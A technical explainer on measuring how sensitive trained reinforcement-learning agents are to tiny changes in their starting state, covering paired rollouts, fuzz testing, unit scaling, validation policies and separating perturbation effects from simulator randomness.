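# Measuring how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to small changes in its initial state

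## What is compared, and what the comparison is for

Sensitivity to initial conditions is how much a small change in a system's starting state alters its later behaviour. An experimenter can measure it in a learned agent, a program whose behaviour was acquired through training, by running the agent from a chosen starting state and again from a slightly altered copy of that state, then comparing the outcomes. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Walker Walk, a simulated task in which a flat two-legged figure must walk forward. They changed the starting angle of the figure's torso by 5×10⁻⁴ degrees in either direction and kept everything else the same. Tilting a metre-long rod by that much moves its tip less than a hundredth of a millimetre. After about 50 time steps the runs had clearly diverged, and the total reward varied significantly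 between them.

This is not due to chance, because the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, so the same initial state always produces the same run. The agent was not badly trained either. It was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Young and Pugeault found that agents of this type performed well on average across their tasks.

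### The parts of a run

Balancing a pole on a cart is a smaller example with all the same parts. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the specification page for a common simulated version, describes a cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each time step, the agent receives these four numbers and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The environment then advances by one step and returns the new state and a reward of +1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

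The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the numbers it receives into a push. A rollout is one complete run, its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and its return is the total reward. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps before the run ends. Training often uses a discounted total, in which later rewards count less, but the comparisons described here use the plain sum.

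The initial state is the full configuration of the environment and the agent when the run begins, including any memory the agent carries from step to step. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors. By that rule the walker's torso is also part of the environment, so tilting it does not change the policy. The chapter requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future, so if nothing in the agent or environment is random, the initial state determines the whole trajectory.

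State and observation are the same in cart-pole, but they differ in many tasks. *dm_control* (2020), which documents the task collection that includes Walker Walk, lists 18 dimensions for the walker's state and 24 for what the agent observes. The two differ more in the driving tests in *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022), where the experimenters alter the positions and angles of 100 vehicles while the agent receives camera images. Papers use the terms inconsistently. *MDPFuzz* describes a state as what the agent observes, whereas *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) defines a separate function that turns states into observations. The distinction is useful because an experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

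Suppose the pole starts at an angle of 0.020 radians, with the other three numbers at zero. The experimenter runs the policy to the end and records the return, then resets the simulator and runs the policy again with the pole starting at 0.021 radians. These two runs are paired rollouts, and the extra 0.001 radians is the perturbation. Dividing the difference between the returns by the size of the perturbation gives a simple sensitivity score. The policy, the step limit and any random numbers the simulator uses must be the same in both runs, or the difference can't be attributed to the perturbation alone.

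### Four procedures that look alike

The experimenter makes one small change to the true state of the world before the agent's first action, and changes nothing after that. The agent then receives correct observations of the slightly different world. Pang and colleagues considered making changes at later moments as well but decided against it. Rearranging the traffic halfway through a drive produces a sequence of scenes that no real drive would contain, so a fault that appears there may mean little on a road. Changing only the initial state keeps the rest of the sequence coherent.

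Adding noise to the agent's observations at every step is a different test, because it changes the policy's readings of the body's state and not the state itself. Much of the earlier work on attacking learned agents took this form. The two tests are easy to confuse because one wrong reading can lead to a slightly wrong action and so to a slightly different state, after which the runs may separate just as they do from a changed start. Young and Pugeault offer sensor noise as a reason to care about single perturbations. They also trained a second version of the agent Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the divergence of its predicted futures. In Walker Stand, where the figure only has to stay upright, the measured rate at which neighbouring runs separate fell from 0.169 to 0.065, the largest drop among their seven tasks. Under noisy observations, however, the new version received about as much reward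 in Walker Stand as the old one, though it received more in four other tasks. The two properties are therefore related, and a good result on one is some evidence about the other but does not replace measuring it.

Ordinary evaluation draws starting states from a distribution. Cart-pole, for example, sets each of its four state variables to a random value between −0.05 and 0.05 at every reset. Averaging the return over many resets measures how well the policy performs, and the walker agents do very well by that measure. But randomly drawn starts rarely include two that are nearly identical, and the average can stay high even when nearly identical starts lead to very different behaviour. Nor do consecutive random seeds produce nearby starts. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains that a user can pass a seed when resetting an environment. The seed fixes the random generator that picks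 the start, so seeds 7 and 8 yield unrelated starts.

A broad survey of initial states can also serve as a local one if it is dense enough. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated lunar lander from four million evenly spaced starts and mapped those that ended in failure, roughly 0.5% of the total. The failures were clustered in some regions. Each start consisted of two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of an initial push. One of the driving tasks in the same study has 406, which is too many to cover with a grid.

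Retraining is the remaining source of confusion, because an agent trained again with another random seed may act differently in exactly the same state. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training eleven agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games. They then altered game states, for instance by removing one of the player's shelters in Space Invaders, and computed how similar the agents' choices of action were. High scores did not guarantee similar choices. The procedure resembles a perturbation test because the experimenters alter a state, but it compares several agents in one state, whereas paired rollouts compare one agent's behaviour from two states. It therefore measures the robustness of the training procedure, which could be low even if small changes to the initial state never affected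 any individual agent's behaviour.

### Three uses

The most direct use of the comparison is to find failures. Pang and colleagues built a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs to find ones that cause failure. Here the inputs are initial states. The fuzzer estimates the sensitivity of each start by a paired comparison and spends more effort on the sensitive ones. It keeps an altered start for further work if the return fell or the run passed through unfamiliar states. In one driving task it found about 162 crashes from some 3,480 altered starts in twelve hours, while two hours of random sampling beforehand had found one. In one of the fuzzer's crashes, a stationary car with nothing touching it accelerates without steering and hits a fence five seconds later.

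The study counts crashes rather than all differences in behaviour, because a well-trained agent can often recover after departing from its original course. When a driving agent's steering was forced hard to one side in one frame out of a hundred, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision; with half the frames forced, 11.5% did. A crash counts only if an optimal policy could have avoided it from the altered start, since otherwise the crash would be due to the start rather than the agent.

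For this purpose the sensitivity score needs to be only roughly right. It directs the search, and a separate test detects failures, so a misleading score does little harm beyond wasting computing time. Mazouni and colleagues rebuilt the fuzzer and compared it with plain random testing, using the same number of tests for each. The fuzzer found more failures in six of seven tasks and matched random testing in the lunar lander task. This result supports the fuzzer as a whole but doesn't show how much the sensitivity score contributed, because the fuzzer also favours altered initial states that lower the return.

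One bad pair of runs is enough to show a failure, but a claim of robustness up to a given size of perturbation covers every smaller perturbation, in every direction, and no number of well-behaved pairs can test them all. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) instead derives a bound for a policy that swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. If the initial perturbation is below this bound, two runs will finish no more than 0.05 apart. The bound is small, and the guarantee applies near the upright position. This is a modest result for a very simple system, but it has the right form because it specifies the size of the change, the measure of separation and the region where the guarantee applies.

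More often the claim is comparative. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault perturbed the start of Humanoid Walk, a task with a more complicated simulated body, by 10⁻⁴ units and plotted ten of the resulting trajectories. The trajectories spread apart under the original policy but stayed close together after further training aimed at stability. This is good evidence that the second policy is steadier than the first around that start, but by itself it provides little evidence about starts far away.

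What is supposed to stay the same also matters. Young and Pugeault, in the 2024 paper, call a policy robust if its behaviour stays consistent and its performance stays reliable under noise or attack. A buyer of a warehouse robot might care only about reliable performance, but someone who has to stand next to the robot will also want consistent behaviour.

The third use is to learn what a policy does near a given start by observing its behaviour from outside. The experimenter may have no access to the network, as with a commercial driving system, but can still set up a situation, let the agent run, alter the situation slightly and watch again. Some methods of explaining an agent's decisions use the same idea, reporting what the agent would have done if some feature of the state had been different, such as a stop sign missing from a junction. The aim here is to find the behavioural range, meaning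 the distinct kinds of trajectory the agent produces from starts close to the given one. Pang and colleagues treat the sensitivity score as an estimate of a start's potential to provoke "diverse behaviors", and they also read a larger score as a sign that the model is less robust there. Mazouni and colleagues repeat the first reading in their account of the method, saying that altering the start gives more diverse results when sensitivity is higher.

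Comparing two runs shows only that they started from two particular states and ended differently by some amount. Conclusions about the agent's robustness, or about its range of behaviour from nearly identical starts, are inferences from that difference, and both can be wrong. Young and Pugeault started Dreamer V3 on a cart-pole task from states only 10⁻⁴ units apart. The trajectories diverged but kept circling within a region of high reward, so a comparison of returns could easily miss the divergence. Returns can also differ when the behaviour is of the same kind. If the pole falls at step 180 in one run and step 240 in the other, in the same direction and for the same reason, the returns differ by 60 but the agent has shown only one kind of behaviour. How well a difference in outcomes supports either conclusion depends on how the experimenter chose the pair of starting states, what else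 varied between the runs, and which feature of the outcome the experimenter compared.

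## Choosing which starting states to change, and by how much

The choice of starting states limits what the scores can describe. For each task, Young and Pugeault drew 20 starts from the environment's distribution of initial states and averaged the results, so the average describes the policy in the situations where it normally begins. They also checked smaller samples and found that the estimated rate at which runs separate had settled by 20 starts.

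A fuzzer favours sensitive starts. The one built by Pang and colleagues picks each start with a probability proportional to its sensitivity score, so the average score of the starts it picks will overstate how sensitive the policy usually is. A tester concerned about one particular start, such as the charging dock where a robot begins every shift, can skip the sampling and try many perturbations of that start.

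The number of starting states that can be tested usually depends on how long each run takes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. It began with 10,000 starting states for MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, but only 100 for the driving simulator CARLA. In twelve hours, random testing completed about 627,000 runs in MountainCar and 2,400 in CARLA.

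It's worth reading the state back from the simulator before each run to confirm that the intended change was made. Mazouni and colleagues found that the original fuzzer's code often failed to make it. In Coop Navi, a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. Those states changed during the runs, so the fuzzer altered final states instead of starting ones. The same code also computed perturbed starting states for the sensitivity estimate but never loaded them. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about one alteration in five changed nothing.

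### Why the change comes at the beginning

Pang and colleagues alter only the initial state, which keeps the run coherent. In a trial, they found that editing the surroundings partway through a drive could influence the driving policy's decisions. But their runs have ten frames per second, so a van moved between frames jumps from one lane to another in a tenth of a second.

Pang and colleagues admit that this choice can miss faults. If a policy mishandles a situation that arises only late in a drive, the test won't reveal it unless one of the altered starts leads to that situation. They leave generating realistic altered paths to future work.

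The tester can partly avoid this problem by saving the full state of the simulator and the agent midway through an ordinary run, then using it as a new initial state. In a deterministic system, resuming from the saved state reproduces the rest of the original run, which the tester can compare with a run from a perturbed copy. If the agent has a memory, that memory still describes the unaltered scene, so it will not fully match the perturbed one. The mismatch is much smaller if a van has moved by a millimetre than if it has moved across a lane.

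### Variables and directions

Testers alter only the part of the initial state that they have chosen to expose. Mazouni and colleagues' version of CARLA has 406 numbers per start. Kang and colleagues describe a version with 66, including the ends of the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and alter 63 of them. Users of *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, a reusable version of the fuzzer, have to supply their own code for generating and altering starts, according to its PyPI page.

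A test can miss faults if it never changes one of the starting state's variables. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues alter the car's position but keep its velocity fixed, so their test can't find failures that depend on the initial velocity. They do this to avoid invalid starts, such as the valley bottom at zero velocity. This example is puzzling, since they describe the task as climbing from the bottom of the valley by swinging back and forth.

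The noise that Pang and colleagues add when they create new starts differs by task:

- In CARLA, they add normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to vehicle positions.
- In BipedalWalker, they alter the type of ground, using integers drawn uniformly between 0 and 4.
- For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and for Coop Navi, they give no figures.

If the CARLA positions are in metres, about a third of the draws move a vehicle by more than a metre along a given axis. Shifts of that size are reasonable for generating new traffic scenes but large for a test of sensitivity to small changes. The fuzzer uses a separate perturbation to estimate sensitivity, which is described in the published algorithm only as small and random.

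Perturbing each start in one random direction takes few runs but can miss a great deal. If the policy is sensitive to just one of 406 variables, that variable typically receives only about a twentieth (1/√406) of the perturbation's length, because the perturbation is spread over all of them. Young and Pugeault perturb each state variable separately, which takes 18 perturbed runs for the walker and also shows which variable matters. For the 63 variables in CARLA, this method would need 64 runs per start, counting the unperturbed one, and twelve hours would cover about 37 starts. Testing both signs, as they did when they tilted the walker's torso each way, nearly doubles the number of runs. The extra runs can be worthwhile when a start lies close to a boundary, such as where the policy switches from braking to steering, because only one sign will cross it.

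Perturbing variables separately can miss the policy's strongest reaction, which may occur when two variables change together. A reasonable compromise is to perturb each variable separately at a few starting states, then perturb in several random directions across the variables that noticeably affected behaviour.

### Metres, radians and a single size

Pang and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation with the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because the walker's state mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, this size depends on the units chosen.

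The score depends on the unit even when only one variable is changed. The torso tilt of 5×10⁻⁴ degrees is 8.7×10⁻⁶ radians, so the same pair of runs gives a score 57 times higher in radians. This does little harm as long as every comparison uses the same variable and unit, because all the scores change by the same factor.

When a change involves two variables, the choice of units can affect which starting state looks more sensitive. Suppose a tester moves the cart in cart-pole by 0.01 metres and tilts the pole by 0.01 radians. The size of the combined change is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, and both variables contribute equally. If the tester records the position in centimetres instead, the size becomes √(1² + 0.01²), or almost 1, and the tilt contributes very little.

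Suppose the tester moves the cart by 0.01 metres at start A, and the returns differ by 5. At start B, the tester tilts the pole by 0.02 radians, and the returns differ by 8. The table gives the scores under four ways of measuring the size of the change.

| Measure of size | Size at A | Score at A | Size at B | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.01 | 500 | 0.02 | 400 |
| Centimetres and radians | 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 400 |
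| Divided by the spread of starts | 0.35 | 14.4 | 0.69 | 11.5 |
| Divided by the limits of the task | 0.0042 | 1,200 | 0.095 | 84 |

A fuzzer that chose between these two starts in proportion to their scores would pick A 56% of the time if the units were metres and about 1% of the time if they were centimetres, even though the agent and the task are the same.

Dividing each change by the natural spread of its variable before combining them keeps the total size from depending on the choice of units. For changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ in variables with spreads s₁ and s₂, the size is √((Δ₁/s₁)² + (Δ₂/s₂)²). Switching the first variable from metres to centimetres multiplies both Δ₁ and s₁ by 100, so the size stays the same.

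The tester still has to decide what counts as natural spread. In cart-pole, all four variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Dividing by this standard deviation gives the third row of the table. But during a run the cart may move up to 2.4 units from the centre, while the pole may lean only up to 0.21 radians. Dividing by these limits instead gives the fourth row, where A's score is fourteen times B's.

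Scaling each variable by its spread across starting states is better for testing how the policy copes with ordinary variation between runs. For most other purposes, scaling by the variable's standard deviation over ordinary runs is safer. This also works for a variable that has the same value at every start, whose starting spread is zero and can't be used as a divisor. A tester who perturbs one variable at a time doesn't need to combine units and can report the results as reward per radian or reward per metre.

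Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the number of variables. If the noise in CARLA is added to two coordinates of each of 100 vehicles, the perturbation typically has a size of about 14 (√200), even though each coordinate moves by about 1. This makes it hard to compare scores from tasks that alter different numbers of variables.

### Tasks without small changes

In some tasks, the starting state can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. In Taxi, a policy drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. Mazouni and colleagues alter the starting state by changing the taxi's position, the passenger's position or the destination. The smallest possible displacement is one cell. A new destination gives the policy a different goal, so it isn't a small change.

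Distances between numerical codes for categories mean even less. The ground in BipedalWalker includes grass, steps, pits and stumps. If a program codes grass as 1, stumps as 2 and pits as 3, then changing grass to a pit has size 2 and changing grass to a stump has size 1, but a pit isn't twice as different from grass as a stump is.

For such tasks, it is clearer to define a set of permitted edits and report separately how often each kind changed the outcome, such as starting the taxi one cell away or starting the passenger one cell away. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ adds nothing if every edit has the same size, and misleads if the sizes come from arbitrary codes. Rewording the instructions to an agent built on a language model raises the same difficulty.

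### How small and how large

Numerical precision limits how small a change can be. Young and Pugeault chose 10⁻⁴ as small enough to count as arbitrarily small but large enough to avoid precision errors. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values around 100 are about 8×10⁻⁶ apart, so adding a millionth to a position of 100 metres leaves it unchanged. A slightly larger change may be rounded to a different size, so that the tester then divides by the wrong number. If the agent's network uses a coarser format than the simulator, a change can affect the physics at once but reach the policy only after it has grown.

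A perturbation size of 10⁻⁴ isn't right for every system. In their appendix, Young and Pugeault vary the number of starting states and the length of the calculation, but not the perturbation size. They also apply the same 10⁻⁴ to metres, radians and velocities, so one variable may move much further than another relative to its natural spread.

A large perturbation changes the task. Tilting the cart-pole's pole by 0.001 radians gives nearly the same problem, but tilting it by 0.1 puts it outside the range of normal starts, and tilting it by more than 0.21 puts it past the angle at which the run ends. Beyond some tilt, a difference in return reflects a harder problem rather than the agent's sensitivity. With a simulated body, even a numerically small perturbation can change the task. If a small turn of the hip pushes a foot into the floor, the simulator may throw the body upwards, and the runs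 will separate for a reason that has little to do with the policy.

A tester can often use the purpose of the test to choose a size between these limits. If workers can place a robot to within a centimetre of its mark, then a centimetre is a sensible perturbation, even if the runs also separate after a change of a micrometre. Without such a guide, a tester can try several sizes, each ten times the last, and report the score for each, because the score usually depends on the size.

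### Starts that no policy could handle

An altered starting state should be valid, meaning it could exist in the task, and solvable, meaning some policy could succeed from it. A start in which two cars occupy the same space is invalid. A start in which a car is a metre from a wall and moving towards it at motorway speed is valid but unsolvable, because no driver could avoid the crash.

To meet both requirements, Pang and colleagues keep altered starts within the task's legitimate range and run the simulator's own validation checks where these exist. These checks can detect overlapping cars, but they are weaker evidence that a start is solvable, because solvability depends on what an optimal policy could do and nobody has an optimal policy to test. In ACAS Xu, many of the crashes came from starts in which the two aircraft would collide unless they turned. Such a start is solvable if there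 is time to turn, but not if the aircraft are too close together, and a range check on each variable may not distinguish the two cases.

Kang and colleagues use a second, independently trained policy as a substitute for the optimal one. When the agent under test fails from an altered start, they run this validation policy from the same start and count the failure only if the validation policy succeeds. For each task they chose the available policy that failed least often in random testing, with failure rates of 0% in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA.

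If the validation policy succeeds from a starting state, that is strong evidence that the state can be handled successfully. In CARLA, though, the policy may have succeeded in easier traffic than the tested agent faced. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the simulator randomly decides which way other vehicles turn at junctions, and that testers can't fully control this.

Failure by the validation policy shows much less, because the start may be impossible or a better policy could handle it. The check discards the start in both cases, so it loses every real failure that the two policies share. Agents trained in the same simulator may share quite a few, since a situation that is rare in training is rare for both. A safety tester would particularly want to know about these failures, because replacing one agent with the other wouldn't fix them. The check can also discard a real collision because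 the validation policy was too slow. In CARLA, a run counts as a failure if the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps, even if it hits nothing.

Kang and colleagues call the check conservative but don't report how many real failures it removes. Their figures suggest that, for random starts in CARLA, it discards at most about a third of the agent's failures, since the tested agent failed from 7.2% of starts and the validation policy from 2.5%. The actual loss may be much smaller, because 6.6% of random tests in the main experiment produced a failure that passed the check. But the 7.2% comes from only 1,000 starts, so sampling error could make the 7.2% and 6.6% rates differ by a percentage point or more. These figures are weak evidence about starts chosen by a fuzzer, which are harder by design, so the validation policy may fail from them more often.

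Adding validation policies would recover some of the lost failures. If a start counts as solvable when any policy succeeds from it, each new policy can only add to the list of solvable starts. It is better to keep the starts from which every policy fails in a separate list of unresolved cases than to delete them, and to inspect a few by hand.

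## Telling the effect of the change from chance

A difference between paired rollouts measures sensitivity only if the perturbation caused it. The simplest check is to run the policy twice from the same unaltered starting state and compare the two runs, step by step as well as by return. If they are identical, as they were for Young and Pugeault's deterministic walker, then any difference that appears after a perturbation is due to it. If they differ, chance alone can separate two runs from this state, and the typical size of that difference is the noise floor. A perturbation must produce a larger difference to count as having an effect.

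### Where the randomness comes from

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists the usual sources of randomness. Three of them remain after training, when the finished agent runs: the environment, the policy and the graphics processor. The newer version of the standard Atari simulator ignores the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. A policy may also draw its action from a probability distribution, and an agent built on a language model usually does so for every word. Many calculations on a graphics processor can give slightly different results each time unless the programmer turns on a deterministic mode.

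When all of these are controlled, runs repeat exactly. In the deterministic version of Atari, a policy that always takes its highest-rated action produces 100 identical trajectories in 100 runs. A tester can often make runs repeat by having the policy always take its most probable action, but if the deployed agent will sample its actions, the tester is evaluating a different policy from the one deployed.

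Timing inside the simulator is harder to control. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes a simulated mobile robot whose runs can differ because of event scheduling, image processing, the speed of the neural network and delays in messages between components.<br>

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also names floating-point arithmetic as a cause. But rounding errors alone are repeatable, as *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out. Results can differ between runs when parallel processing changes the order of the calculations, because adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a different total.

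Chance and colleagues measured how much positions vary between repeated runs in CARLA by running each of six junction scenarios 1,000 times with fixed routes. When only pedestrians were present, their positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of position reached 59 cm. The standard deviation stayed below 1 cm in every scenario when they discarded everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at or below 75%. Even then, it reached several millimetres in some scenarios with vehicles, so a single pair of runs can't reliably reveal the effect of moving a van by one millimetre.

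Small variations in position can change the outcome. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving policy, and the number of safety violations changed between runs in 31.3% of them. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, collided, got stuck, or got stuck and then forced its way into several collisions. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found results that varied between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios in a newer CARLA benchmark, but in only 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

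The fuzzer that Pang and colleagues built estimates a start's sensitivity from one pair of runs. Mazouni and colleagues found that two of the four tasks it was originally tested on, BipedalWalker and CARLA, are stochastic. Pang and colleagues could have controlled the randomness in BipedalWalker by resetting the random generator before each run. This wouldn't fully work in CARLA, because of the random turns at junctions mentioned earlier. Without such control, a start whose return varies a lot by chance will tend to get a high sensitivity score, and the fuzzer will keep selecting it.

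Noise can also hide programming errors. In Coop Navi, as described earlier, the original code never loaded the perturbed starts. After Mazouni and colleagues fixed the other bug in that task, this one would have made every sensitivity score zero, which the program couldn't handle, so it crashed. In a noisy simulator, the same bug would have produced plausible scores.

Two identical runs don't prove that a simulator is deterministic. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, two runs would agree about 99.4% of the time, and even 100 runs would all agree about 74% of the time.

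### How large a score chance can produce

Suppose the returns from one starting state follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10, and each run is independent of the others. The difference between two returns is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√2, or 14.1. The average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), which gives

σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 11.3.

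Two runs from the same start therefore differ by 11.3 on average. If the second run starts from a state perturbed by ‖Δ‖ = 0.01 and the perturbation has no effect, the average score is still 11.3/0.01, or about 1,130. With ‖Δ‖ = 0.001 it would be about 11,300. A score that grows tenfold each time the perturbation shrinks tenfold is a warning sign that the difference comes from chance, although a real jump in behaviour can produce the same pattern.

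This noise can hide a real effect. If the perturbation lowers the average return by 5, the true change is 500 per unit of perturbation. But the average absolute difference between single runs rises only from 11.3 to 12.0, so subtracting the noise floor gives a score of about 70. The score is too low because the noise and the effect partly cancel in some pairs.

It is better to average the returns from each start before taking the difference. With 100 runs from each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4. A measured difference of 5 then has a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 7.8, which gives a score between 220 and 780. With ten runs from each start, the interval would include zero. Averaging reduces the noise but does not remove it. Two sets of 100 runs from the same start still have averages that differ by about 1.1, which gives a spurious score of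 113.

### Shared random seeds

Using the same random seed for both runs can reduce the noise at much lower cost. If the same gust of wind hits the agent at the same moment in both runs, it affects both returns in a similar way and largely cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. In symbols,

Var(r − r_Δ) = Var(r) + Var(r_Δ) − 2 Cov(r, r_Δ),

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two returns rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9 in the example above, the average difference due to chance falls from 11.3 to 3.6.

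Two runs that share a seed receive the same list of random numbers, but they may not use each number for the same purpose. Suppose a traffic simulator draws a number whenever a vehicle reaches a junction, to decide which way it turns. In the original run, a van arrives just before a lorry, so the van gets the seventh number and the lorry gets the eighth. In the perturbed run, the van starts a centimetre further back and arrives just after the lorry. The vehicles swap numbers and may both turn a different way. The agent would then face different traffic before its policy has reacted to anything.

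If a simulation makes one extra random draw, every later draw can get a different number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. The first random number decides whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, the second sets the incubation time and the third decides whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw, and the second number decides person 2's infection instead. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore cause person 2 to be infected, even though the model contains no link between them. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that runs with the same seed quickly lose their correlation after the first such difference.

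Paired rollouts are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to find starts from which small differences grow, and the seed fails once the runs separate. If the runs match for 200 steps and then jump apart, a tester can't tell from the returns whether the policy or the reshuffled random numbers caused the jump.

A placebo can reveal the weakness. Buffalo and colleagues suggest a vaccine that has no effect but still uses a random draw. The equivalent here is to run the agent twice from the unperturbed start with the same seed, drawing and discarding one extra random number in one of the runs. If the outcomes differ, the match between the runs depends on the order of the draws. Identical outcomes don't rule out the problem in other runs.

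Giving each source of randomness its own generator helps, as Nagarajan and colleagues did for their training runs. An extra draw for the weather then doesn't change the traffic's numbers, but the van and the lorry can still swap numbers, because both draw from the traffic generator. Buffalo and colleagues calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "van 12, third junction", so the van gets the same number no matter when it arrives. Klein and colleagues use a related method, which in some applications cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision by more than a factor of ten.

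These methods require access to the simulator's code and a decision about which events count as the same in both runs. If a different van reaches the junction first in the second run, the random number could be assigned to the van or to the place in the queue. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different results. Setting the seed does not control variation that comes from the computer's timing.

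A state saved midway through a run is incomplete without the random number generator's current position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a task in which software tools fail at random, then resumed each one several times with the same seed. The resumed copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because they had restarted the list of random numbers from the beginning. Saving the generator's position fixed this. The final grade was the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the error.

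### Comparing two sets of runs

When the tester can't match the randomness, the alternative is to let it vary and compare the full range of outcomes from each start. Buffalo and colleagues note that reshuffled random numbers do no harm here, because runs with independent seeds still give a correct picture of the outcomes from any one start. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the policy many times from the original start and equally often from the perturbed one, with a new random seed each time. Alternate between the two, so that changes in the computer's load affect both.
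2. Calculate the average absolute difference in return over all pairs that contain one run from each start.
3. Calculate the same average over all pairs of different runs from the original start, which gives its noise floor, and then over all pairs from the perturbed start.
4. Subtract the mean of the two averages in step 3 from the average in step 2. The result is the excess over the noise floor.
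5. To get an interval, draw new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the excess each time without comparing a run with its own copy. The middle 95% of a few thousand results is an approximate 95% interval.

The interval is unreliable when the excess is close to zero. In that case, the tester can pool all the runs, then repeatedly divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the excess. If the observed excess is larger than 95% of these values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

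All of this assumes that earlier runs don't influence later ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by independent chance from tests whose results vary because something has changed between runs, such as a file left behind by the previous run. More repeats don't help with the second kind, and the tester has to restore exactly the same state before every run.

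The table shows what the procedure would give with unlimited runs, if returns from the original start have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Returns from the perturbed start | Difference in means | Average difference between starts | Average difference within the perturbed start | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 300, standard deviation 10 | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Mean 295, standard deviation 10 | 5 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
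| Mean 280, standard deviation 10 | 20 | 21.0 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Mean 300, standard deviation 30 | 0 | 25.2 | 33.9 | 2.7 |
| Mean 300, standard deviation 2 | 0 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The last row shows why both starts need repeats. The perturbation made the agent much more consistent, but a tester who subtracted only the original start's noise floor (11.3) from the average difference between the starts (8.1) would get a negative number and might conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

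The excess shows whether the outcomes differ, but it is a poor guide to how far the average moved. A fall of 5 in the mean produces an excess of only 0.7. The difference in means is therefore worth reporting alongside the excess, with its own interval.

### When the average stays the same

The means in the last two rows are equal, so comparing them would show no difference however many runs the tester made. In the 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues give the example of a car that hits no pedestrians in five runs and two in each of the other five. It averages one collision per run, the same as a car that hits one pedestrian every time, but only the first car sometimes drives safely.

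A perturbation can make an agent's results more variable without changing their average, by moving the agent close to a point where chance decides between two courses of action. Suppose a delivery robot consistently earns about 300 from the original start by taking a corridor. From the perturbed start, it takes a shortcut and earns 400 in half the runs, and gets stuck and earns 200 in the other half. The average is still 300, but the robot is much less dependable.

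A tester can detect such changes by plotting the returns from both starts and comparing their standard deviations, their lowest few per cent and the share of runs that fail. Rare failures take the most runs to detect. If a perturbation raises the failure rate from zero to 3%, a tester needs about 100 runs from the perturbed start to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

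## A sensitivity score from the difference in reward

The fuzzer that Pang and colleagues built computes its sensitivity score for a starting state in three steps:

1. Draw a small random perturbation Δ and add it to the starting state.
2. Run the policy from the original start and from the perturbed one, with the same step limit, and record the returns r and r_Δ.
3. Calculate |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖₂, where ‖Δ‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

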